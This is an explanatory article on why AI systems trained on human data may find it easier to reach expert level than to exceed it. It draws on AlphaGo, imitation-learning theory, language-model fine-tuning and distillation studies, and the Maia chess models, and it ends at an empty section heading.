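# Reaching human-expert level and going beyond it: why the two can be different problems for systems trained on human data

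## Learning from human examples and learning from results

Computer systems usually learn a skill from examples of people doing it, such as the games of strong players or the text of books and web pages, or from the results of their own attempts, such as winning a game or writing a program that passes its tests. Many of the best-known artificial intelligence (AI) systems do both, copying people first and practising afterwards.

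Copying human examples can bring a system up to the level of its sources quickly, because the people who produced them have already done the slow work of finding good answers. But the examples don't include moves that no person has thought of, so a system must get any improvement on its sources from somewhere else. Researchers disagree about how much of a problem this is.

The board game Go is the easiest place to compare the two kinds of training. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves a turn and about 150 moves a game, so the number of possible games is some 360 digits long. The paper describes AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind that in October 2015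 became the first to beat a professional player on the full board without a handicap. DeepMind trained a neural network (a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, the weights) on human moves, then copied it and trained the copy further on the results of games. The copy had the same structure and starting weights, so the main change was the training signal.

### One position, two training signals

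AlphaGo's network takes a Go position as input and outputs a probability for every legal move. Researchers call such a rule a policy and write p(a | s) for the probability it gives to action a (here, a move) in state s (here, a position). Training changes the network's weights, which changes these probabilities.

Suppose that the position comes from the record of a game between two strong amateurs. In imitation learning, also known as behaviour cloning, the training signal is the move that Black actually played. The rule for changing the weights is

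Δσ ∝ ∂ log p_σ(a | s) / ∂σ

where σ stands for the weights, Δσ for the change in them, ∝ for "is proportional to", and a for the person's move. The derivative gives the direction of change in which the logarithm of that move's probability climbs fastest, so each step makes the human move a little more likely. Because of the logarithm, a surprising move brings a bigger correction. Minus the log-probability, which practitioners call the cross-entropy loss, is about 0.7 for a move that the network rated at 50% and 4.6 for one that it rated at 1%. Silver and colleagues ran this rule over 28.4 million positions from games by players of 6 to 9 dan, the upper ranks on the KGS Go Server. The rule has no term for who won, so the loser's moves counted exactly as much as the winner's.

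Language models are trained the same way, with words in place of moves. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, described the process in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. The system gets the first four words of a text and guesses the fifth, and then training adjusts its weights so that the correct word would have been slightly more likely. Developers call this stage pretraining. In practice, the system predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

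Now take the same Go position with no record attached. The network draws a move at random from its own probabilities, so that a 30% move comes up three times in ten, and the game goes on against an earlier version of the network until one side wins. In reinforcement learning the training signal is that result. AlphaGo's rule is

Δρ ∝ (∂ log p_ρ(aₜ | sₜ) / ∂ρ) · zₜ

ρ stands for the weights of the copied network, t for the move number, and zₜ for the final result for the player who made the move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The action a is now the network's own choice. A win makes that choice more likely next time and a loss makes it less likely.

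Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50%, move B 30% and move C 20%. AlphaGo's last layer computes these probabilities from a score for each move, using a formula called softmax. When training makes a move more likely, that move's score rises in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and every other move's score falls in proportion to its own probability. If a person played B, the scores of A, B and C change in the proportions −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2, and a modest step changes the probabilities to about 48%, 32% and 20%. If the network itself chose A and went on to lose, training makes A less likely, so the directions reverse. The proportions are then −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2, and a step of the same size gives about 48%, 31% and 21%. The network's other moves in the lost game also become less likely, including the good ones, because a whole game yields only one result.

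A single step of reinforcement learning often moves the network in the wrong direction, so the method relies on averages over many games. Suppose the network chooses moves A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that they lead to a win 45%, 55% and 50% of the time. If the result z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the moves' average results are −0.1, +0.1 and 0, and the network's overall average is −0.02. The average change in a move's score is its probability multiplied by the difference between its average result and the overall average, which gives −0.040 for A, +0.036 for B and +0.004 for C. The network therefore drifts towards B, but slowly, because the change after any one game is typically more than ten times larger and its direction is mostly luck. With these numbers, it takes about 160 games for the drift towards B to become as large as the noise. Silver and colleagues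 reduced the noise a little on a second pass by subtracting from z the result they already expected from the position, so a win from a winning position counted for less.

When a network learns by imitation, training changes a move's score, on average, by the share of people who play the move minus the probability the network gives it. Suppose half of strong players choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. Once the network gives the moves those same probabilities, the difference is zero for all three and training stops changing the network. A remains its top choice even if B wins more often.

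### The Elo scale

Go and chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, after Arpad Elo, the physicist who designed the system for chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger side wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

For a gap of 200 points the exponent is −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is 0.76, so the stronger side wins about 76% of the time. A gap of 400 points gives 91%, and at 1,000 points the weaker side wins about one game in 300, which means that testers need either a great many games or opponents of intermediate strength to measure gaps that wide. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with the exponential function in place of the power of ten, but their own example, 79% for a gap of 230 points, fits only the power of ten.)

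Only the differences between ratings affect predictions, so the scale has to be fixed to a known player. Silver and colleagues fixed theirs to Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo beat, at 2,908 points. On that scale, the version of AlphaGo that ran across many machines was rated 3,140. The 232-point gap corresponds to a 79% chance of AlphaGo winning a game, which is consistent with the match. Fan Hui lost eight of the ten formal and informal games used in the calculation.

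The top of the human range on the Elo scale is the rating of the best living player, and the scale itself has no marker for human level. A program's rating can rise past that point, so the scale is useful for checking whether progress slows there. A slowdown would appear as a bend in the program's rating curve at that level.

### Four meanings of "superhuman"

Most tasks are not contests with a winner, so "better than humans" is often vague. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) defines it in four ways, each comparing a system's squared error, averaged over a set of questions, with a different human standard. In his notation, a is the correct answer to a question, âᵢ is person i's answer, m is the number of people, and E is the average over questions.

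In this example, three people each estimate two distances. One is exactly right on the first distance and 6 km too high on the second. Another is 6 km too high on the first and exactly right on the second. The third is off by 2 km in the same direction on both. The two right-hand columns give the largest average squared error a system can have and still count as superhuman.

| Cunningham's term | Human standard | Formula | Third person 2 km too low | Third person 2 km too high |
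|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The typical person | (1/m) Σᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Medium | The average of everyone's answers | E[(a − (1/m) Σᵢ âᵢ)²] | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| Strong | The best single person | minᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] | 4 | 4 |
| Super-strong | Whoever is best on each question | E[minᵢ (a − âᵢ)²] | 0 | 0 |

Cunningham notes that either the medium or the strong standard can be harder to meet. The averaged answer beats the best individual when people's errors point in different directions and cancel, but not when the errors point the same way. Even the super-strong standard is not always the hardest. If one person guesses 3 km too high and another 3 km too low, the average is exactly right and beats them both.

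Whether a result counts as superhuman can depend on the definition. On a set of difficult mathematics problems that Cunningham cites, a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The best model at the time of his essay scored 84%, far above the student but below the medallist. In Go, beating the world champion shows superhuman play in the strong sense. The super-strong sense would require something like beating a committee of all living experts that always found the best move any of its members could see.

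The human range runs from an ordinary person to the best living expert, so its upper edge is Cunningham's strong standard. On some tasks, no system could do better than that. A sentence means what readers generally take it to mean, so it is hard to see how a system could understand sentences better than the best readers do. Other tasks have answers that don't depend on human judgment, but their tests are scored against answers people gave. If people labelled the photographs in a test, a program that spots a dog they all missed is marked wrong. Scores on such a test would level off near human level however able the program became, so a flat curve may not be evidence about how the program learns.

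### Catch-up growth and frontier growth

Ord made the disputed claim in the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (October 2025). He argued that large language models learn so heavily from human data that they climb towards the human range more easily than they go beyond it. He grants that they surpass people at certain tasks, but he expects learning at least to slow near the top of the range, where models can no longer copy the best human techniques, "like a country shifting from fast catch-up growth to slower frontier growth". A poorer country can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that richer countries have developed, but once it reaches the frontier it has to invent new ones.

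The claim is about the source of the training signal. In the same essay, Ord says that reinforcement learning took systems through the human range without any kink in the curve, and he cites DeepMind's programs for Go and Atari video games. He had explained in his interview with 80,000 Hours that a system can learn skills no person has where there is an objective way to rate good play. He thinks this works best on narrow tasks (DeepMind's superhuman Go program, he points out, could not have played tic-tac-toe against a child), and he calculates that it yields far less information per unit of computing than pretraining does. A bend at human level on tasks where models mostly imitate people would therefore support his claim, as would the absence of a bend on tasks where they train on results. The claim is harder to test now that developers train language models in both ways. A model might pass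 human level smoothly only because reinforcement learning took over from imitation before progress slowed.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes a claim closely related to Ord's. It describes a single slowdown when training data has to be better than anything human experts could supply, after which progress can accelerate again.

Some researchers, including David Silver of the AlphaGo team, expect systems trained on human data to plateau. Silver and the computer scientist Richard Sutton wrote that the knowledge available from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). According to Fortune (2026), Silver has also argued that only reinforcement learning could lead to AI that surpasses human knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares see no special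 barrier. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a system's design and computing power limit it more than the human origin of its data does.

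## Why learning from human examples is fast

DeepMind's dataset from the KGS Go server contains 29.4 million positions from about 160,000 games. A system that learns by imitating the players therefore gets about 184 corrections per game, one for each move, while a system that learns from results gets only a single win or loss.

When Silver and colleagues trained two networks on the same records of human Go games, the one trained on moves did better on new positions than the one trained on results. The policy network, which predicts moves, was correct on 60.4% of its training positions and 57.0% of new ones. The value network, which estimates how likely a position is to end in a win, had an average error of 0.19 on its training positions and 0.37 on new ones, because it had memorised the games' results. Neighbouring positions differ by only one stone, and all the positions in a game share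 one result, so the 29.4 million positions held only about 160,000 separate results. To fix this, DeepMind had AlphaGo play more than 30 million further games against itself and trained the value network on a single position from each.

A system learns more from each game by imitation than by reinforcement learning, but imitation can still take a lot of computation. AlphaGo's imitation stage ran for about three weeks on 50 graphics processors, while the reinforcement learning that followed took one day on the same number. The reinforcement learning started from the network trained by imitation, which could already play sensibly.

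### The combination lock

Examples also spare a learner from having to find good behaviour by chance, which matters most when success is rare. A lock, for instance, might open only after 30 correct choices in a row, each left or right, and give no sign of progress before the end. There are 2³⁰ possible sequences, so random trial succeeds about once in 1.07 billion attempts. At one attempt a second, the first success would take 34 years on average.

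Suppose a lock opens only after 30 correct choices between two options, and a reinforcement learner gets a reward of 1 for opening it and 0 otherwise. AlphaGo's rule multiplies every weight change by the result, so the weights don't change until the first success, and until then the learner is only guessing. One demonstration supplies all 30 answers at once. The task is hard to learn by trial and error because the learner gets no feedback on individual choices. If the lock clicked after each correct one, the learner would make at most 30 mistakes.

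Theorists have long used such locks to study exploration, the part of reinforcement learning that consists of trying things out. A common method, ε-greedy, takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one now and then. According to the textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), its cost on a combination lock grows exponentially with the number of steps. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a rough guide removes this exponential cost. The guide could be a policy that learned from demonstrations. It plays most of each attempt and the learner plays only the end, then the learner takes over earlier and earlier as it improves. The learner's shortfall from the best possible policy is then at most on the order of

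C · H^(5/2) · S^(1/2) · A / T^(1/2)

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of samples. C measures how well the guide covers the states that the best policy would visit. The guide may choose badly at many steps as long as it reaches those states often enough. If a task doubles in length and has twice as many states, the formula calls for 64 times as many samples (with C unchanged). Doubling the 30-step lock makes random trial about a billion times slower.

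In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get down two ladders and a rope, jump over a skull and climb another ladder to reach the first key. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained a program with one recorded game, but the program never copied the recorded moves. It started its attempts near the end of the recording, learned from the score how to finish from there, and then started a little earlier. It reached 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the recording. The recording helped only with exploration, because it supplied starting points rather than labels. Training still took two weeks on 128 graphics processors.

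A learner can also solve a lock without demonstrations if it can see when it has taken a wrong turn. It can then treat every action as promising until it has tried it, and this "optimistic" exploration also avoids the exponential number of attempts. Uchendu and colleagues point out that such exploration requires an estimate of the learner's uncertainty, which is hard to get from neural networks that work from images.

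The 30-choice lock is harder to learn, because each sequence of choices leads to its own ending and one failure reveals little about the others. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) analyses this kind of problem as a tree that branches in two at every step. It measures learning by regret, which is how much worse the learner does in total than an optimal expert. Over N attempts, any reinforcement learning method has a regret at least on the order of √(S·N), where S is the number of positions in the tree. A learner whose expert can rate both choices at any point has a regret on the order of ln S. For 30 choices, √S is about 46,000 and ln S about 21. The expert's first rating rules out half of the tree, the next rules out half of what remains, and so on. This expert provides more than a record of its own choices, because it can rate the choices at any position the learner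 reaches.

There is also a guarantee for learning from records alone. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) covers a learner that picks, from a set of candidate policies Π, the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the expert's own policy is in the set, then with probability at least 1 − δ

D² ≤ 2 · ln(|Π| / δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of candidates, and D is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the learner's complete runs differ from the expert's and is zero when they match. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, so if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, a longer task does not by itself require more demonstrations.

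### Go networks that only copied

Go programmers measured how well a program imitated strong players by how often its top choice matched the move a player had made, in games kept out of its training. In 2007 the program Crazy Stone reached about 35% with a large database of stone patterns. In 2014 Clark and Storkey reached 44.4% with an eight-layer neural network. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, raised the figure to 55.2% with twelve layers, and AlphaGo's policy network reached 57.0% in 2016. One member of Maddison's team, a 6-dan amateur, matched the recorded move about 52% of the time on a random sample. Strong players often prefer different moves in the same position, so a score near 100% was unlikely.

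Small gains in accuracy greatly improved playing strength. Maddison and colleagues tested networks of several sizes against GnuGo, an older program that relies on search, with each network simply playing its top choice.

| Network | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, small | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, larger | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers | 54.5% | 94.7% |
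| 12 layers | 55.2% | 97.2% |

In AlphaGo's networks, small gains in predicting expert moves came with large gains in playing strength. Silver and colleagues played networks of three sizes against the one they used in the match with Fan Hui. The smallest predicted 54.6% of expert moves and won 36% of its games, while the largest predicted 55.9% and won 67%. The difference in strength is about 220 Elo points, or roughly one amateur dan rank, for 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. In a game of 150 moves, that is about one more expert move per player, and a single bad move can lose a game of Go.

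Accuracy is an imperfect guide to strength because it counts every move equally. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2016) beat Maddison's accuracy by only about two percentage points, but their best network won 72.6% of its games against the open-source program Pachi, compared with 11.0% for Maddison's. Part of the gain came from training the network to predict the next three moves instead of one. The best network also learned from professional games, while the KGS records came from amateurs.

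Without search, these networks played like good amateurs. AlphaGo's policy network had an Elo rating of 1,517, above Pachi (1,298, or 2 dan on KGS) and below Crazy Stone (1,929, or 6 dan). At that rating, it would win about one game in 3,000 against Fan Hui, who was rated 2,908. Tian and Zhu's network held a steady rank of 3 dan playing people on KGS. So a network that had copied professionals still played well below them, and AlphaGo needed search to reach professional strength.

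### A thousand examples for a language model

After pretraining a language model, developers fine-tune it by training it a little further on a smaller set of examples of a particular task. Two studies in early 2025 found that about a thousand examples could be enough to greatly improve a model's mathematical ability.

Two studies fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem contest for strong high-school students. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. Its score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems to 15. It reached 56.7% when the researchers also made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025)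 trained it on 817 examples, and its score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. The starting scores differ because *LIMO* averaged 16 randomly varied attempts per problem, while *s1* used the model's single most likely answer.

The choice of examples mattered more than the number. Muennighoff and colleagues drew their 1,000 from a pool of 59,000, and training on the whole pool gave no substantial further gain. Training on a random 1,000, or on 1,000 chosen only for length or only for variety, gave much worse results. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on 100,000 examples from a public collection, and its AIME score fell to 6.5%.

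The examples didn't even have to be right. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 set correct. The model can't have learned much mathematics from them. It more likely learned to work through a problem at length and check its steps, using mathematics it already knew.

Ye and colleagues tested this by training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This older model has the same size and design, but its pretraining included less high-quality mathematical text and code. It scored only 10.0%. Alibaba had already tuned both models for chat after pretraining, and that tuning may explain part of the gap.

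Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put a number on how little a pretrained model may need. The hypothesis in the title is that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly brings it out. They define the complexity of a task as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T, given a model with weights θ

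The program includes everything that someone has to add to the model, whether code, examples, changed weights or a prompt. The shortest program that solves 90% of a set of school arithmetic problems would presumably be very long without a model and may be short with one. The researchers can't compute the exact minimum, so they look for short programs that work. On some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance.

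They also compared models at different stages of training. After pretraining alone, models could perform strongly, but typically only with megabytes or gigabytes of additions. Later training cut this by several orders of magnitude. Both 2025 studies started from a model that had already been through later training, so pretraining probably doesn't fully explain their results. Critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) add that on many tasks scores keep rising with much more fine-tuning, which the simple form of the hypothesis doesn't predict.

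Pretraining helps with exploration too. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this help with a coverage coefficient:

C_cov = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over all prompts x and answers y

π_ref is the pretrained model and π* is the best policy that training could reach. Informally, C_cov is the number of answers someone has to draw from the pretrained model before a good one turns up by chance. On the 30-step lock, a model that picks left or right at random has a coefficient of about 1.07 billion. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time opens the lock with probability 0.9³⁰, about 4%, so its coefficient is about 24. At 80% a step it is about 800.

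Foster and colleagues proved, for a simplified type of model, that any training method that works by sampling from the model needs at least on the order of C_cov or exp(R_max/β) samples, whichever is smaller. R_max is the largest possible reward, and β is the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model. Clever exploration can reduce the number of answers that somebody has to check, but it can't reduce the computation below this minimum.

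### Copying a stronger model

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote the reasoning in the s1 examples, and several models, including DeepSeek's R1, helped write LIMO's. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. It is fast for the same reasons as imitating people. Every token of the stronger model's answer is a label, and the student doesn't have to discover good reasoning by luck.

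Early attempts to imitate stronger models were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks their training examples didn't cover well. The raters hadn't noticed that the models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy.

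By 2025 distillation was transferring measurable ability, at least in mathematics. The s1 paper reports that R1, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning on millions of samples, scored 79.8% on AIME, and that a smaller model trained on about 800,000 examples of R1's work scored 72.6%. The thousand examples used to train s1 raised its score by 23 points. Measured from the same starting score, the 800,000 examples added about 46 points, or twice the gain for 800 times the data, though the two students had different teachers. Neither student outscored its teacher. Gemini, which taught s1, scored 60.0%, and s1 scored 56.7% at its best.

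These results contradict the 2023 finding less than they might seem to. The later students started from models with much better pretraining and trained on worked reasoning in the subject of the test. Some of the improvement transferred to other subjects. LIMO's score on a set of doctoral-level science questions rose from 48.0% to 66.7%.

Distillation has since become a political issue, because it may help explain how quickly Chinese companies have followed American ones. American developers such as OpenAI have accused Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models.

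We can't infer how much distillation helps companies catch up with a leader from how quickly they catch up. A company that trained on the leader's outputs would trail by some months, and so would one that independently worked out the same methods a little later.

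## Where pure imitation stops

In the distillation experiments, the students came close to their teachers' scores without passing them. A short proof shows that a system that copies its sources exactly can't outscore the best of them. In long tasks, an imperfect copy can also score well below its sources, because its mistakes lead it into situations the sources never recorded.

### The average of the sources

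Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider a set of k experts whose choices make up the training data. For each position x, one expert picked at random supplies the move. If expert i plays move y with probability fᵢ(y | x), then y appears in the data with probability

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

which is the average of the experts' probabilities. Imitation training stops changing a network once its probabilities match those in the data, so a fully trained network plays each move exactly as often as the experts do on average.

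A policy's expected score is the sum over moves of each move's probability times its reward. If the network's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, its expected score is the average of theirs, so it can't be higher than the best expert's.

Suppose a position has one good move, A, worth 1 point, and two bad moves, B and C, worth 0. Player 1 chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%. Player 2 chooses A 60% of the time and C 40%. A network that imitates both players chooses A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, so it averages 0.6 points, the same as each player. If player 1 chose A 80% of the time and player 2 only 40%, the network would still average 0.6, which is better than player 2 and worse than player 1. In both cases the network performs like the typical person in the data, which is the weak standard in Cunningham's list.

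Training would even make a better player worse. For the first pair of players, the network that copies them has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.95. A network that chose A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each would score 0.9 points, but its loss would be 1.26 because it gives too little probability to the players' bad moves. Further training would reduce how often it chooses A to 60%.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any set of probabilities. It also assumes that every expert is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, which is often false. Suppose one player finds the best move 90% of the time in openings and 50% in endgames, and another player does the reverse. Over an equal mix of openings and endgames, each player averages 70%, and so does a network trained on both players' moves in all positions. If the first player supplied all the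 opening moves and the second all the endgame moves, the network would average 90%. Zhang and colleagues note that this kind of weighting might let a network outperform its best source, but they leave the analysis to later work. Written text probably has some of this weighting, since people write more about subjects they know.

The ceiling also applies only to a network that picks its moves at random according to the probabilities it has learned. In the three-move example, a network that always played its most probable move would choose A every time.

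### Small slips in long tasks

The averaging proof covers one decision at a time, in positions like those in the data. In a long task, a network's own decisions determine which positions come next. Suppose a network learns to steer a racing kart from recordings of a good player. The recordings mostly show the kart near the middle of the track. A slight steering error moves the kart towards the edge, where the network had few examples to learn from, so another error is more likely and takes the kart further out.

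Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that because of these compounding errors the guarantee for an imitator worsens with the square of the task's length. Their bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the total cost of a run (lower is better), π is the imitator and π* is the expert. T is the number of steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is how often the imitator's choice differs from the expert's in positions the expert reaches.

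The bound contains T² because the imitator makes about Tε errors over T steps, and in the worst case each error ruins every remaining step, up to T of them. For a 100-step task with an error rate of 0.001, T²ε is 10, so the imitator could ruin 10 of its 100 steps on average. That figure allows for all the errors coming at the start. If errors are equally likely at every step, the worst case is about 5.

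Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which errors do build up this way. A system predicts each item from the one before. In training it always sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own last output. With an error rate of 0.001 in training, their formula gives about 4.7 wrong items out of 100, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't carry over.

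Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner performs the task, and the expert gives the right action for each position the learner reached. Those positions and answers join the dataset, and the learner trains again on everything collected so far. In a racing game, after several rounds, the data include the edge of the track as well as the middle, and show how the expert would steer back from the edge. In tests on the racing game Super Tux Kart and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

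For a learner whose error rate is ε in the positions it reaches itself, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1, a task of 100 steps with an error rate of 0.001 has an extra cost of at most 0.1, compared with 10 before. The comparison flatters DAgger a little. Its full guarantee has a further constant term, and an error rate of 0.001 is harder to reach in the learner's own positions, which are more varied than the expert's.

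DAgger also helps little when mistakes are permanent. If a single error can spoil the rest of the task even when an expert takes over, u can be as large as T, and the total error can again grow with the square of T. A chess player who loses the queen for nothing will usually lose the game even if a grandmaster plays the remaining moves. DAgger also needs an expert who can answer questions about new positions, so a developer who has only an archive of old games or a collection of web pages cannot use it.

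### When length stops mattering

An error rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps can mean that one run in ten contains a single error, or that one run in a thousand is wrong at every step. A hundred times as many runs contain an error in the first case, and Ross and Bagnell's bound has to allow for that case.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* bounds the chance that a learner departs from what the expert would do at any point in a run. If the expert always acts the same way in the same position, the learner behaves exactly as the expert would until its first departure. That departure therefore happens in a position the expert could have reached, so the expert's records are enough to estimate how likely it is. What the learner does afterwards in unfamiliar positions doesn't affect the bound, because a run can lose at most its full value.

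With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's average score then falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

R is the largest possible total reward for a run, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of demonstrations. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05, and a reward of 1 for completing the task, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, regardless of the task's length.

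The dependence on length comes back if any of several conditions fails:

- If every step earns its own reward, R grows with the length of the task, and so does the number of demonstrations needed. It grows in proportion to the length, where the older analysis had the square.
- If the learner uses a separate policy for each step, the number of candidates multiplies with every step, which adds another factor of the length. Language models avoid this because they use the same weights for every token.
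- If the expert sometimes acts differently in the same position, the shortfall generally shrinks with the square root of n. Halving it then takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. With a reward at every step, the number needed can again grow with the square of the length.
- If no candidate policy matches the expert, more data can't remove the remaining error, and under the usual measure of that error its cost grows with length.

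The researchers tested the prediction with networks that copied expert networks, so that a perfect match was possible. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average score stayed about the same at every task length. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, longer tasks did not make the copies noticeably worse. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, the copies did get worse with length. The researchers attribute this to the expert network, which had to be more complicated to handle longer sequences.

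Recorded human behaviour meets these conditions less well than the networks in the experiments did. Strong players choose different moves in the same position, and there may be no candidate network that matches a person who was thinking about things the network never sees. The guarantee also covers only how far the learner falls short of the expert, so even when it holds, more demonstrations only bring the learner closer to the expert's level.

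### What the records leave out

The largest public source of chess data is Lichess, a free website where people had played more than a billion games by 2020. According to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020), Lichess records contain the positions players faced, the moves they made and the time they took. A player may spend several minutes working through variations and rejecting most of them, but the record shows only the chosen move and the time taken. A network trained on these records has to produce the same move in a single pass, without any example of the calculation behind it. Published mathematics has a similar gap, since papers seldom include failed attempts. The missing reasoning may be part of why a thousand examples with worked reasoning improved language models so much.

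Context can make up for a little of what is missing. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave their network each player's previous six moves along with the current position, its accuracy in predicting people's next moves rose by about 3 percentage points. The earlier moves may hint at the player's plan. Letting the network search ahead made its predictions 5 to 10 points worse, so computer search was a poor substitute for the players' own thinking.

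The records also contain few games by the best players. The average rating on Lichess was 1525 in 2020, and only 10% of players were above 2000. These ratings use a descendant of the Elo system and are not comparable with those on the Go scale. A network that copies everybody will mostly copy average players. Developers can keep only the strongest players' games, as DeepMind did with its 6 to 9 dan records, but a stricter filter leaves less data.

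Another approach is to train a single network on games at all levels and include both players' ratings in the input, as Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) did in *Maia-2*. A user can then ask for the move of a 1200 or 1700 player. The ratings come in bands of 100 points, but everyone above 2000 shares one band. A request for the strongest play therefore returns something like the average of a group that runs from good club players to the world champion, and most of that group is presumably near the bottom of the range. The developers have since extended the scale, and the current version on their website, Maia Chess, covers ratings from 600 to 2600.

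### Copying people at chess

Maia-2's predecessor, Maia, is a good test of pure imitation because its developers wanted it to copy human play, mistakes included. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg started from the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They trained nine networks on human games instead, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. They then tested each network on about 500,000 new positions from each band, measuring how often its top choice matched the move a person had played.

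Each Maia network was best at predicting the moves of players near its own level, usually one band higher. The network trained on 1100-rated players was most accurate for players rated around 1200, at 50.8%, and the one trained on 1900-rated players for players at its own level, at 52.9%. Maia was also better than Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, at predicting players' serious mistakes.

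Strong engines matched people much less often. Leela matched at most 46% of moves and Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, 41%. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish could look made it weaker, but it still did not play like a weaker person. At every setting, it matched the moves of 1900-rated players more often than those of 1100-rated players.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also point out that 12 million self-play games are enough to take Leela from random moves to a superhuman rating of 3000 on its own scale. Maia, trained on human games, plays like an ordinary club player. Leela also searches when it plays, so the training data explain only part of the difference in strength.

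According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, each version of Maia plays somewhat above the ratings it trained on, because it makes the move that players at that level choose most often. The developers compare playing against Maia to facing a committee of 1100-rated players instead of one. This is consistent with the proof, which doesn't cover a network that always plays its top choice.

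Later networks predict human moves better. Maia-2 predicted 53.3% of moves on average across skill levels, compared with 51.4% for the best of the original networks on the same test. Its probability for the correct move also rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of a sample of positions, compared with 1% for the original set of networks. *ChessMimic* goes back to a separate network for each 100-point rating band, adds the clock to the input, and predicts moves better than Maia-2 in every band. Its accuracy falls between those of two sizes of a newer model, Maia-3. All these gains are in predicting what people do, so a perfect version of Maia would make an 1100-rated player's mistakes as often as the player does.

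### Copying an engine at chess

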